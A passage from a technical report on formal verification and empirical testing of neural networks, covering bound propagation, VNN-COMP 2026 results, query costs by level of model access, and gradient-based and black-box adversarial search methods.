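The lower line can be any λz with λ between 0 and 1, since all of these stay below the ReLU. With λ = ½ for both neurons, the example gives y ≥ x₁, so y is at least −1. With λ = 0 it gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. α-CROWN improves these slopes, one or more per neuron, by following gradients, much as training improves weights. It cannot help with P1, where the limit stays at 3 because the upper lines have no adjustable slope.

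### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound takes over at this point. Suppose the verifier splits first on the sign of a:

| Case | Limit on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0 | b/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | P1 holds |
| a ≥ 0 | a + b/2 + 1 ≤ 3 | Split on b |
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | a + b = 2x₁ ≤ 2 | P1 holds |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | a = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | P1 holds |

Three final cases cover the whole input square, so P1 is true.

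These limits ignore the condition that defines each case. The omission does no harm here, but it would if the property were y ≥ 0. In the case where a and b are both at least 0, y equals 2x₁, which falls to −2 somewhere in the square, although not where the two conditions hold. β-CROWN brings the conditions back in by subtracting multiples of a and b:

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁a − β₂b, with β₁ and β₂ at least 0

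The inequality is valid because a and b are not negative in this case. With both multipliers at 1, the right-hand side is 0, which proves the property. β-CROWN uses gradients to find good multipliers and slopes together, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program for each case. The remaining computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which runs fast on graphics processors (GPUs). Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that the software behind α,β-CROWN, which combines all these methods, can bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one pass.

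A verifier can also split the input ranges. If it cuts the range of x₁ at 0 and at 0.5, the upper lines give limits of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4 for the three pieces, and P1 follows without fixing the sign of any neuron. This works well for a controller with five inputs, but with thousands of pixels, cutting each range even once would produce far too many pieces.

The 2026 verification contest shows how much splitting adds. SuperSimple, which computes CROWN and α-CROWN limits but never splits, proved 54 properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, according to Ladner and colleagues. α,β-CROWN, which does split, proved 139.

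### Why this is still an encoding

Bound propagation takes a similar amount of computation to running the model, and it doesn't pass a list of constraints to a general-purpose solver. It is still a symbolic encoding, because its bounding lines are constraints that hold for the whole input set. Someone has to supply a valid pair of these lines for every kind of operation in the network, whereas a tester who runs the network needs only software that can execute it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* states that the verifier can handle a nonlinear operation if a program can efficiently compute linear bounds for it. α,β-CROWN has such rules for multiplication, division, tanh and trigonometric functions, among others.

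The tools in the contest differ widely in what they support. Bright accepts only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. Agate could not process operations whose output shape depends on the input. Even α,β-CROWN's library needed repairs before Vorobyov and Ilyushin could use it on a small transformer. It had recorded the shapes of some operations for one input at a time, so it failed when branch and bound supplied many.

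### The supposed limit of a few thousand neurons

By 2019, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues had handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, though formal verification is still often said to work only for tiny networks. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying AI systems from samples of their behaviour. They argue that formal methods become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons because the verification problem is NP-complete, and they cite Reluplex, which did stop at about 300 ReLUs. But NP-completeness does not set such a threshold.

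The contest VNN-COMP 2026 is a newer test, in which thirteen tools took part. Anyone could propose a benchmark, meaning a set of networks and properties with a time limit for each property. The limits in one benchmark normally had to total no more than six hours. The organisers ran the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Ten tools used the same type of machine, with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 GB of memory. A new version of VNN-LIB, the common input format, allowed properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network.

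A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. That track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 individual tasks. The best tool on each benchmark scored 100, and the others scored in proportion to their points, so a perfect total was 2,400. The leaders were:

| Tool | Score | Tasks settled | Proofs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 |
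| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 |

α,β-CROWN also led the extended track, which had six benchmarks with less support among the participants. It had won the year before as well, when seven tools competed, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. Its developers had just added a step that cuts away parts of a case that they have already shown to be safe. They put the saving at over half the running time on some control problems. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code.

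Several results contradict the limit that Levy and Perl give. The largest network in these results was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, whose standard version computes about 13.6 million ReLUs per image. The benchmark had 18 properties, with an average of 20 minutes for each. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. For another benchmark, Edoardo Manino turned 100 random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables into networks, much as in the proof of NP-completeness. Four tools solved every one. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT also solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within 116 seconds each, including those that Reluplex had failed to solve.

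The ranking is an imperfect comparison of the tools. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and many benchmarks return from earlier years, so developers can tune their tools to them. Some answers were also unreliable. The organisers penalised one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, a count that includes reported violations without a valid counterexample. The VGG-16 results are still strong evidence that verification can handle networks of that size, because four separately developed tools proved most of the same properties and none found a counterexample.

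### What makes a network hard to verify

If size decided the matter, the tools should have done best on the smallest networks. The results look quite different:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 |
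| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 |

One reason is the number of inputs that may change. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. Stanley Bak, who proposed the benchmark, chose the images and pixels at random. The lattice networks have only two inputs, and most of the weights in the larger ones are zero. Five tools settled all 32 lattice tasks, including SobolBox, even though its sampling cannot prove that a property holds.

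Unstable neurons matter more than neurons in general. A program called ReluSplitter demonstrates this by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. A small case is easy to write by hand. If a neuron's input a stays between 0 and 1.5, the neuron is stable and its output is a. The expression

0.75 + ReLU(a − 0.75) − ReLU(0.75 − a)

has the same value, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. A tester who ran the two versions would see no difference, while a verifier now has up to four cases in place of one. On a benchmark of 120 such tasks, some with original and some with rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled everything, but PyRAT managed only 94.

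The poor results on the table's two middle-sized groups are due to the networks' architecture. The traffic sign networks round most of their weights and activations to +1 or −1. The rounding function jumps at zero, so no pair of straight lines can bound it tightly. No tool proved any of these networks' 45 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36, and no tool settled the other nine.

Transformers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, and apply softmax to the results. Each step needs its own linear bounds, and the errors accumulate. The contest's transformers classify small colour pictures, and each colour value can change by up to one level out of 255. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties within the 100-second limit for each. This 61.5% success rate understates what it would achieve on an unselected sample, because the benchmark's proposers had removed the pictures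 that CROWN could prove without splitting. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but some of these may be wrong. The proposers had also removed nearly all pictures for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and on ordinary image classifiers it settled only 49 of 200 tasks, compared with 160 for α,β-CROWN.

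### Training for provability

Training can make proofs easier. In certified training, the training program computes limits on the outputs for a neighbourhood of each example and penalises the network if those limits allow a wrong label. The network then learns weights that keep the limits tight, but it is usually somewhat less accurate as a result.

Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures per network. Out of 60,000 tasks, 2,994 timed out. That is only 5%, but it amounts to about 35 days of computing without an answer. The rate differed greatly from one network to another, as these three classifiers of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, illustrate:

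| Network and permitted change per colour value | Correct on unchanged pictures | Correct and proved robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

The last two networks have the same architecture. The one in the bottom row was checked over a neighbourhood four times as wide in each direction, yet it produced far fewer timeouts. Kaulen had trained it to withstand that larger change, which probably left it with fewer unstable neurons, but it misclassifies over 40% of unchanged pictures. Because of the timeouts, the share of test pictures that the wide network classifies both correctly and robustly at 2/255 is known only to lie between 60.28% and 74.61%.

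The contest used 60 of these tasks, chosen to include many of the hardest. α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck 33. Kaulen concludes that verification time is becoming a bottleneck for research on robust networks, since a better training method has limited use if nobody can confirm its guarantees.

### Changing the model to suit the verifier

Some networks enter the contest in the form that people would use. One of the CIFAR-100 classifiers is almost identical to ResNet-18, a widely used design. In other cases, the proposers had to change the model or leave part of the system out:

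- **Vision transformers.** The α,β-CROWN team reduced the number of layers and attention heads and made the layers narrower. They also replaced layer normalization, which rescales numbers by an average and spread that change with each input, with batch normalization, which uses constants from training and is therefore linear. The two networks classify only about 60% of unchanged pictures correctly.
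- **YOLO, a detector that locates objects in pictures.** The team replaced its backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network. The property requires only that at least one predicted box still identifies the object.
- **Database indexes.** The original system uses one network to choose which of several others to run. Few tools support that switch, so the proposers trained one larger network to do the whole job.
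- **A drone controller.** The proposers replaced the equations of the drone's motion with a small ReLU network that approximates them. A proof of stability holds for the approximation, and the real equations may differ from it.
- **Sentence classifiers.** A language model first converts each sentence to a list of 30 numbers. Verification covers only the small network that classifies this list, with about 4,000 parameters, and leaves out the language model.

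Each change is reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare verifiers, but a proof about a modified network does not apply to the original. An engineer checking a finished product usually cannot replace its parts, and testing the product by running it requires no such changes.

### The memory limit

Fast bound propagation needs a GPU, and the GPU's memory is another limit. The memory has to hold the weights, the coefficients of the linear bounds and, in α-CROWN, the adjustable slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use on a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons. The weights take about 4 GB, but computing CROWN bounds for 2,048 input sets at once took 26.8 GB, more than the contest's GPUs have.

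They tried two ways of splitting the work between two GPUs, both borrowed from the training of large models. The first, tensor parallelism, divides the matrices and the calculation. For this network it halved peak memory to 13.5 GB per GPU. In deeper networks, however, the program had to use intervals for some of the middle layers, which loosened the final limits. With six layers, these differed from the single-GPU limits by as much as 792, so they were still sound but would prove very little.

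The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights and reassembles each matrix just before the program needs it. It produced the same limits as a single GPU. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on fully connected networks with layers of 4,096 or 8,192 neurons, but barely fell on narrower networks.

Neither figure applies to branch and bound, where the slopes take up most of the memory. α-CROWN can need separate slopes for each neuron, each case and each output that it bounds. For one classifier of handwritten digits, the weights took up about 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Dividing the weights between two GPUs slightly increased peak memory use, from 1,537 MB to 1,541 MB on each. One of the contest's vision transformers, with 0.3 MB of weights, needed 1,020 MB to process 78 cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes. Until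 someone does, extra GPUs will let verifiers load wider networks but won't make the hard search any smaller.

### A claim about a production-size model

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) reports verifying a logistics model with 105.8 million parameters, which would make it close to VGG-16 in size. The model plans transport for Airbus's Beluga cargo aircraft by assigning jigs, the frames that hold aircraft parts, to flights, racks and production schedules. The verification program first attacks the model and, if no attack succeeds, bounds its outputs with the α,β-CROWN library. In tests on ten problems, with inputs allowed to change by up to 5%, the program found counterexamples for six and reported proofs for four, taking 2.6 seconds on average.

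One bounding pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, so the speed is plausible. Deshmukh and colleagues' conclusion is harder to accept. They say that the model keeps satisfying its constraints, such as weight limits and rack capacity, on 40% of the problems. But their condition for a proof is that the lower bound on the correct label's score exceeds the upper bound on every other score. Meeting this condition shows that the model's choice stays the same, but not that the choice satisfies the constraints, so a model that always overloaded the same rack would pass.

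The reported peak memory of 380 MB is also puzzling, because 105.8 million parameters at the usual four bytes each take up about 423 MB before any calculation begins. Lower-precision numbers or a partial measurement could explain this, but Deshmukh and colleagues mention neither. Their results for handwritten digits raise a more serious doubt. For one network, the share of pictures that they report as correct and proved robust rises from 18% when each pixel may change by 0.01 to 77% when it may change by 0.06. The true share cannot rise, because any picture that is robust to the larger change is also robust to the smaller one. They drew 512 pictures at random for each setting, which could shift a result by about four percentage points, too little to explain a rise of 59.

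An error in their program or in the table seems likely, and either would also cast doubt on the four logistics proofs. The six counterexamples are more reliable, because anyone with the model can check them by running it on those inputs.

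## What running a model costs, and what each level of access returns

A query is one run of a model on one input. In this run, called a forward pass, the computer works through the layers in order and calculates one value for each neuron. With only one input, there are no cases to split and no bounds to keep tight, so the running time grows roughly in line with the amount of arithmetic in the model. Testing a large model takes a long time mainly when it requires many queries.

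### The arithmetic of one query

Most of a forward pass consists of multiply-adds, in which the computer multiplies a value by a weight and adds the result to a running sum. A fully connected layer uses each weight once. A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and uses the same weights at every position. Its number of multiply-adds is

output height × output width × input channels × kernel height × kernel width × output channels

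where a channel is one grid of values, such as the red part of a picture. For the first layer of VGG-16, the image classifier from the verification contest, this gives 224 × 224 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 64, or about 87 million. *PASCAL* (2025), a paper on converting ordinary networks into spiking ones, lists the count for every layer. The total is 15,470,264,320 multiply-adds per picture, or about 31 billion operations if each multiplication and each addition counts separately.

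The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much computation a model needs to run. The last three layers of VGG-16 hold almost 90% of its 138 million parameters but perform only 0.8% of its multiply-adds.

A processor that sustained 10 trillion operations per second would run VGG-16 once in about 3.1 milliseconds. Slower hardware is still practical. *An Analysis of Deep Neural Network Models for Practical Applications* (2016) reports that VGG takes a fifth of a second per picture on the NVIDIA TX1, a small embedded computer. It also finds that running time rises linearly with the number of operations across different networks.

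Testers can also run many inputs together in a batch, which can reduce the time per input. In *Benchmark Analysis of Representative Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2018), ResNet-50, another image classifier, took 5.10 milliseconds per picture with the smallest batch and 1.34 with the largest. According to *Predicting the Computational Cost of Deep Learning Models* (2018), a GPU running VGG-16 with small batches spends most of its time loading the weights of the fully connected layers, and a larger batch spreads that loading time over more pictures. These tests run on software and hardware that engineers have already optimized for ordinary use of the model.

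### Why the number of queries matters more

The total compute for a test is the compute per query times the number of queries. Doubling the number of similar layers roughly doubles the compute per query, whereas in a symbolic encoding a single extra unstable neuron can double the number of cases to check.

The number of runs needed to find a failure depends on how rare failures are and how well the tester chooses inputs. The two-neuron network described earlier breaks property P2 (y ≤ 1.9) on about 2.6% of its inputs, so random testing finds a counterexample after about 39 runs on average. Random testing has no realistic chance of finding the single solution among 2¹⁰⁰ combinations in the earlier 3-SAT network. If one picture in a thousand made VGG-16 fail, random testing would need about a thousand runs on average, or three seconds at the speed above.

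VGG-16 has 150,528 input values, too many for a tester to try every combination. Testers of large models therefore have to choose which inputs to run, and they can choose better if each query returns more information.

### Gradients for a few times the price

The computer obtains a gradient with a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the inputs. This method is called reverse-mode differentiation, or backpropagation. The two-neuron network computes

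a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

At x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, the forward pass gives a = 0.7, b = 0.3 and y = 1. The backward pass then works as follows:

- Both ReLUs are active, so y rises by 1 for each unit of a and by 1 for each unit of b.
- Raising x₁ raises both a and b, so its rate is 1 + 1 = 2.
- Raising x₂ raises a but lowers b, so its rate is 1 − 1 = 0.

The gradient is (2, 0), so the tester should raise x₁ and can leave x₂ alone. Raising x₁ to its upper limit of 1 gives y = 2, which breaks P2, so one gradient and one more query were enough to find a violation. But at x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs are off and the gradient is (0, 0), so the tester has no direction to follow.

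*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that a gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function, and always less than six times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a typical figure of four to five times. The multiple does not grow with the number of inputs, a result that *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls the cheap gradient principle. Computing the gradient also takes more memory, because the backward pass uses values from the forward pass. VGG-16, for example, computes about 13.6 million ReLU outputs per picture, which take up 54 MB at four bytes each, or 3.5 GB for a batch of 64.

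A tester who can see only the outputs can estimate the gradient by finite differences. The tester runs the model on the original input, raises one input value by a small amount h, runs the model again and divides the change in the output by h. For d input values this takes d + 1 queries, or 150,529 for VGG-16. At 3.1 milliseconds each, they take almost eight minutes, while reverse mode takes about a hundredth of a second. The estimate is also less exact, because a ReLU may switch on or off between the two inputs if h is too large, and rounding hides the change if h is too small.

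The one advantage of finite differences is that the same queries give the rates of change for all 1,000 of VGG-16's outputs, whereas reverse mode needs a separate backward pass for each output. Even for all 1,000, though, reverse mode would take about a fiftieth of the computation.

### What each level of access returns

The table lists the levels of access from the least information to the most. In the cost column, d is the number of input values.

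| Access | What the tester receives | Tests it permits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final label | One label | Confirming counterexamples, exhausting a finite set, finding where the label changes | One forward pass |
| Scores | Probabilities, sometimes rounded or only for the top few labels | Searching for inputs closer to failure | One forward pass, or d + 1 to estimate a gradient |
| Full logits | The raw output for every label | The same searches, even where probabilities round to 0 or 1 | Same as for scores |
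| Gradients | The rate of change for every input value | Directed search over many thousands of inputs | About two to five forward passes |
| Activations | The value of every neuron | Measuring which parts of the network a set of tests has used | One forward pass, plus storage |
| Weights, with the right to modify them | All parameters, and the means to compute everything above | Removing neurons, retraining, comparing versions, symbolic encoding | One forward pass per altered model and input, plus any retraining |

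A tester who sees only labels learns whether an input fails, but not how close a passing input came to failing. The tester can still find a boundary by starting with one picture the model labels correctly and one it labels wrongly. The tester runs the model on the midpoint between them, keeps the half where the label changes, and repeats. Twenty queries locate a change of label to within a millionth of the original distance.

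Scores and logits differ because of softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a classifier has two labels with logits 12 and 2. The first label's probability is 0.99995. If its logit falls to 9, the probability is still 0.9991, and an interface that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00 both times. The tester sees no progress, although the gap between the logits has shrunk from 10 to 7. If the interface returned both probabilities unrounded, the tester could recover the gap by taking the logarithm of their ratio.

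Large inputs are also a problem for searches that use only outputs. Ladner and colleagues note that SobolBox, the contest entrant that samples a network's outputs, accepts at most 21,201 input values because of the sequence it uses to spread its samples. VGG-16 takes more inputs than that, so SobolBox can't test it. Attacks that use gradients don't have this limit.

Reading activations requires no extra arithmetic, because the forward pass has already calculated them, but storing them can take a lot of space. The ReLU outputs of VGG-16 for a million pictures would fill 54 terabytes. A tester who has the weights can switch off a neuron and observe how the output changes, but each altered model needs its own runs. Switching off every ReLU of VGG-16, one at a time, would take 13.6 million runs for a single picture, or about 12 hours at the speed above.

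A company that keeps its weights private can still offer any of the other levels of access through an interface, though outside evaluators of large language models may not receive all of them.

### Turning a property into a number

To search for a violation, a program needs a number that it can push down. Testers therefore rewrite a property as a score that is negative exactly when the property fails:

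- For y ≤ 1.9, the score is 1.9 − y.
- For local robustness, it is the original label's logit minus the highest other logit.
- For the ACAS Xu rule that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest of five values, it is the value for "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other four.

The combined score of two requirements is the smaller of their scores if both must hold, and the larger if only one has to. A rule of the form "if A, then B" means "either A is false or B is true", so its score is the larger of the scores for those two conditions.

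DroNet, a network that steers a small drone, provides an example. From a camera image it predicts a steering angle s, in degrees, and a probability p that the drone is about to collide. One property requires that if p is at most 0.1, the angle must be within 5 degrees of straight ahead. Its score is

max(p − 0.1, 5 − |s|)

With p = 0.3 and s = 20, the score is 0.2, and the property holds because the predicted risk is high. With p = 0.05 and the same angle, the score is −0.05, and the property fails. If p is exactly 0.1 and the angle is too wide, the score is 0 even though the property fails. This can be corrected by replacing 0.1 in the score with the next larger number the computer can represent.

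A poor choice of units can also slow down a search that follows gradients. Changing the units of either term multiplies it by a positive constant. This never changes the sign of the score, but it can change which term is larger, and the search works on the larger term first.

### Attaching the property to the network

Adversarial attacks are programs that look for a small change to an input that alters a classifier's label. They work on large networks, but in their usual form they cannot search for violations of the DroNet property, which does not concern labels. In *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) attach the property to the network itself, so that every violation becomes a change of label. Their program, DNNF, works in four steps:

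1. It writes down what a violation would be and splits this into alternatives. DroNet fails if p ≤ 0.1 and s > 5, or if p ≤ 0.1 and s < −5, which makes two separate problems.
2. It adds a layer in front of the network that converts numbers between 0 and 1 to the permitted range of each input, so an attack cannot leave the input set.
3. It passes the inputs along to the end of the network, next to the outputs. A property can then compare the two, as in "the output must exceed the input".
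4. It adds a layer at the end with one ReLU for each condition of the violation, and sums the results.

For the second DroNet problem, the sum is

ReLU(p − 0.1) + ReLU(s + 5)

Each ReLU measures how far its condition is from being met. With p = 0.3 and s = −2, the sum is 0.2 + 3 = 3.2. With p = 0.05 and s = −8, the sum is 0, which means a violation. DNNF lowers the limit of −5 to the next representable number, so a value of exactly −5 does not meet the condition. The extended network also has a second output that is always 0. The network labels an input "no violation" as long as the sum is greater than 0, and an attack then searches for an input that changes this label.

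Unlike the scores above, this sum is never negative. It is positive while the property holds and zero when it fails, so it does not measure how severe a violation is. But its gradient reflects all the unmet conditions at once, which is an advantage over the maximum. The *Property Reduction* page in the documentation for DNNV, a related tool, describes a variant without labels, in which a single output must always stay above 0.

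Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property fails exactly when at least one of the new problems has a violation, so a verifier can work on the extended network as well. The method requires properties made of linear inequalities. It can compare two networks by joining them into one, and it covered 16 of the 17 sets of test problems they collected from earlier work. The 17th concerned how a cruise control system behaves over time.

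Other researchers have applied DNNF beyond neural networks. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trains a network on data from a physical system and uses DNNF to search that network for a counterexample. Someone must then run the real system to see whether it fails too. Shriver's entry in the 2026 contest, Agate, combines all the problems from the first step into a single model. It finished last of thirteen, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

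### What the attacks found

Shriver and colleagues compared five adversarial attacks and TensorFuzz, a program that generates random inputs, with several verifiers. Each program had an hour per problem. On ACAS Xu, where the networks are small, the verifiers did well and were often faster, although the attacks and TensorFuzz still found three violations that they had missed. The other results were more one-sided:

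| Networks | Problems | Violations found by attacks and TensorFuzz | Violations found by verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE, two versions of a self-driving network | 100 | 82 | 33 |
| Two classifiers of handwritten digits | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| DroNet, with over 475,000 neurons | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The median time to find a violation was 16 seconds. The comparison understates what verification can do today, because the verifiers date from 2020 or earlier. They failed on DroNet because they did not support its shortcut connections, which the leading tools of 2026 can handle. One of them, ERAN, was designed only to prove properties and could not report violations.

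The larger DAVE network has eight times as many neurons as the smaller one, but the median time rose only from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds. These times include converting the property, so fixed overhead probably accounts for most of them. The attacks still work at the larger size, but the times are not a good measure of how query time grows with network size.

On ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, TensorFuzz found more violations than any of the attacks, but it found none on DAVE, which has 30,000. The best gradient attack found 74 on DAVE. But DeepFool, another gradient attack, found 44 on the smaller DAVE network and none on the larger one, where other attacks did find some. Shriver and colleagues suspect that DeepFool's default settings were the cause.

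## Searching for failures by running the model

If a property is written as a score that is negative exactly when the property fails, a search program can look for a failure automatically. It runs the model, changes the input in a way that should lower the score, and repeats until the score falls below zero or it reaches its query limit. Search programs differ mainly in how they choose the next input, which depends on how much of the model they can access.

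### Projected gradient descent

A tester who can read gradients usually begins with projected gradient descent, or PGD. For a score s, each step replaces the input x with

x_new = P(x − α · sign(∇s(x)))

Here ∇s(x) is the gradient of the score, and the sign function replaces each rate in it with +1, −1 or 0, according to its sign. The step size α sets how far each value moves. The projection P moves any value outside its permitted range to the nearest end of that range.

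The two-neuron network from earlier sections has inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and computes

a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b)

Property P2 requires y ≤ 1.9, so the score is 1.9 − y. Starting from (0.2, 0.1) with a step size of 0.5, PGD proceeds as follows:

| Step | Input | Output y | Score | Gradient of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 | 1.5 | (−2, 0) |
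| 1 | (0.7, 0.1) | 1.4 | 0.5 | (−2, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0.1) | 2 | −0.1 | |

The second step would raise x₁ to 1.2, but the projection brings it back to 1. The output at (1, 0.1) is 2, so this point is a counterexample.

Using only the sign of each rate keeps the search moving where the rates are small. It also suits sets of inputs in which each value has its own range. If the score were a linear function of the inputs, its lowest value would lie at a corner of such a set, and signed steps would lead directly there. For local robustness, each pixel can move up or down from its original value by at most the permitted change, and must stay between black and white.

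### Flat regions and restarts

If the same search starts at (−0.5, 0.1), the input never changes, because both ReLUs are off and the gradient is (0, 0). This happens at every starting point where −x₁ is larger than |x₂|, and those points make up a quarter of the input square.

The usual remedy is to restart from a random input. In this example, every start outside the flat quarter (except a few exactly on its edge) leads to a counterexample within four steps. The chance that ten random starts all land in the flat quarter is about one in a million (1/4¹⁰).

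With only two inputs, random testing would do about as well for the same amount of computation. Gradients help more as the number of inputs grows. This fits the results of Shriver and colleagues, whose random tester did well on ACAS Xu but found no failures in the driving networks.

Restarts only help if enough starting points lead to a failure. If one start in a million does, a tester needs about a million restarts on average. When the α,β-CROWN team prepared the 2023 vision transformer benchmark, which the 2026 contest used again, they attacked each picture with up to 1,000 restarts of 100 steps, as Ladner and colleagues report. That is up to 100,000 gradients per picture, which would take about 17 minutes on a network the size of VGG-16 at a hundredth of a second per gradient.

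### Masked gradients

A gradient can also be useless across the whole input set. Suppose an engineer adds a step in front of the two-neuron network that rounds each input to the nearest tenth. The outputs barely change, and (1, 0) still breaks P2. But the rounded values are constant between jumps, so the gradient is now (0, 0) at almost every input. PGD therefore stays at its starting point and finds a counterexample only if that point is one. A tester who used only PGD might wrongly conclude that rounding had made the network safer.

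Researchers call such gradients masked or obfuscated. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published methods for protecting image classifiers against small changes. Seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks that took this into account broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

Athalye and colleagues adapted each attack to how the method hid the gradient. When a method included a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, they ran the real step in the forward pass and a smooth substitute in the backward pass. In the example above, the substitute could return its input unchanged, which would restore the gradient at (0.2, 0.1) to (−2, 0) and let the search work. When a method added random noise, they averaged the gradient over many runs.

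They also listed warning signs. The gradients are probably misleading if a search that uses only outputs succeeds more often than one that also uses gradients, because the second search has strictly more information. The same is true if random sampling finds failures that PGD misses, or if PGD still fails with no limit on how much it can change the image.

A network can mask its gradients even if nobody designed it to. The contest's traffic sign classifiers round their activations to +1 or −1, which makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere. SuperSimple, a contest entrant that finds counterexamples only by PGD, settled none of the 45 tasks on these networks, while α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples. The zero gradient would explain why SuperSimple failed, but the cause could also be something else, such as an operation it does not support.

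### Searching with outputs alone

A tester without access to gradients can estimate them by finite differences, but this takes many queries. In *DeepSearch*, Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis (2019) consider such attacks effective but too expensive, because commercial services charge for each query.

An estimated gradient can have an advantage over the exact one because the tester chooses how far to move the input. At (−0.5, 0.1), a small change to x₁ leaves the output at 0, but raising x₁ by 1 takes the output to 1, which reveals the direction that PGD could not find.

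Random search doesn't use gradients. Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced in 2020, picks a square patch at a random place in the picture and changes all of its pixels by the full permitted amount, up or down in each colour. The program keeps the change if the score falls and discards it otherwise. The patches shrink as the search goes on. Each attempt takes one query, however many pixels the patch contains. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, Square Attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best comparable earlier attack. It also succeeded more often than some attacks that use gradients.

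Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, choose the pixels more deliberately. Their program first runs SIFT, a standard image-processing method, to find the parts of a picture that stand out to a human viewer, such as corners and edges. It then treats the search as a turn-based game in which one player selects a part of the picture and the other decides how to change the pixels there. The tree of possible moves is far too large to explore in full, so the program samples it with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many sequences of moves at random and returns more often to the branches that gave the best results.

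Wicker and colleagues found the method competitive with attacks that use a network's internals, and applied it to traffic sign recognition. They also proved that the game can converge to the smallest change that alters the label. This result concerns the long run, so a tester cannot use it to decide how many queries to allow.

DeepSearch first treats the network as if it were linear within the permitted range. For each input value, it tries the lower and upper limits while holding the other values fixed, and notes which limit gives the lower score. It then sets every value at once to the limit that gave the lower score. If the result is not a counterexample, it repeats the procedure from that input.

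In the two-neuron network, DeepSearch can find a failure even when it starts in the flat quarter. From (−0.5, 0.1), it sets x₁ to 1 and gets an output of 2, which already breaks P2. Its moves are long enough to leave the flat region, whereas a gradient only describes how the output changes near the current point.

One pass takes at least one query per input value, about as many as estimating a gradient. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 3,072 queries. To reduce this number, DeepSearch changes neighbouring pixels in groups. With blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, a pass needs 192 queries. Once DeepSearch finds a counterexample, it repeats the search with a tighter limit on the changes to find one closer to the original picture.

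Zhang and colleagues argue that the straight-line approximation works because each pixel is allowed to change only slightly. The approximation becomes less reliable over wider ranges. DeepSearch also sets values to the ends of their ranges, so it can miss a failure that occurs only when several values change by part of the permitted amount.

### Sampling around many pictures

The searches above start from one picture and use the score as a guide. Downing and Bultan, in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, show how much a tester can find without any guide. Their tool, MuL2, takes a set of correctly classified pictures, adds random noise of a fixed total size, and records every noisy picture that the model labels differently.

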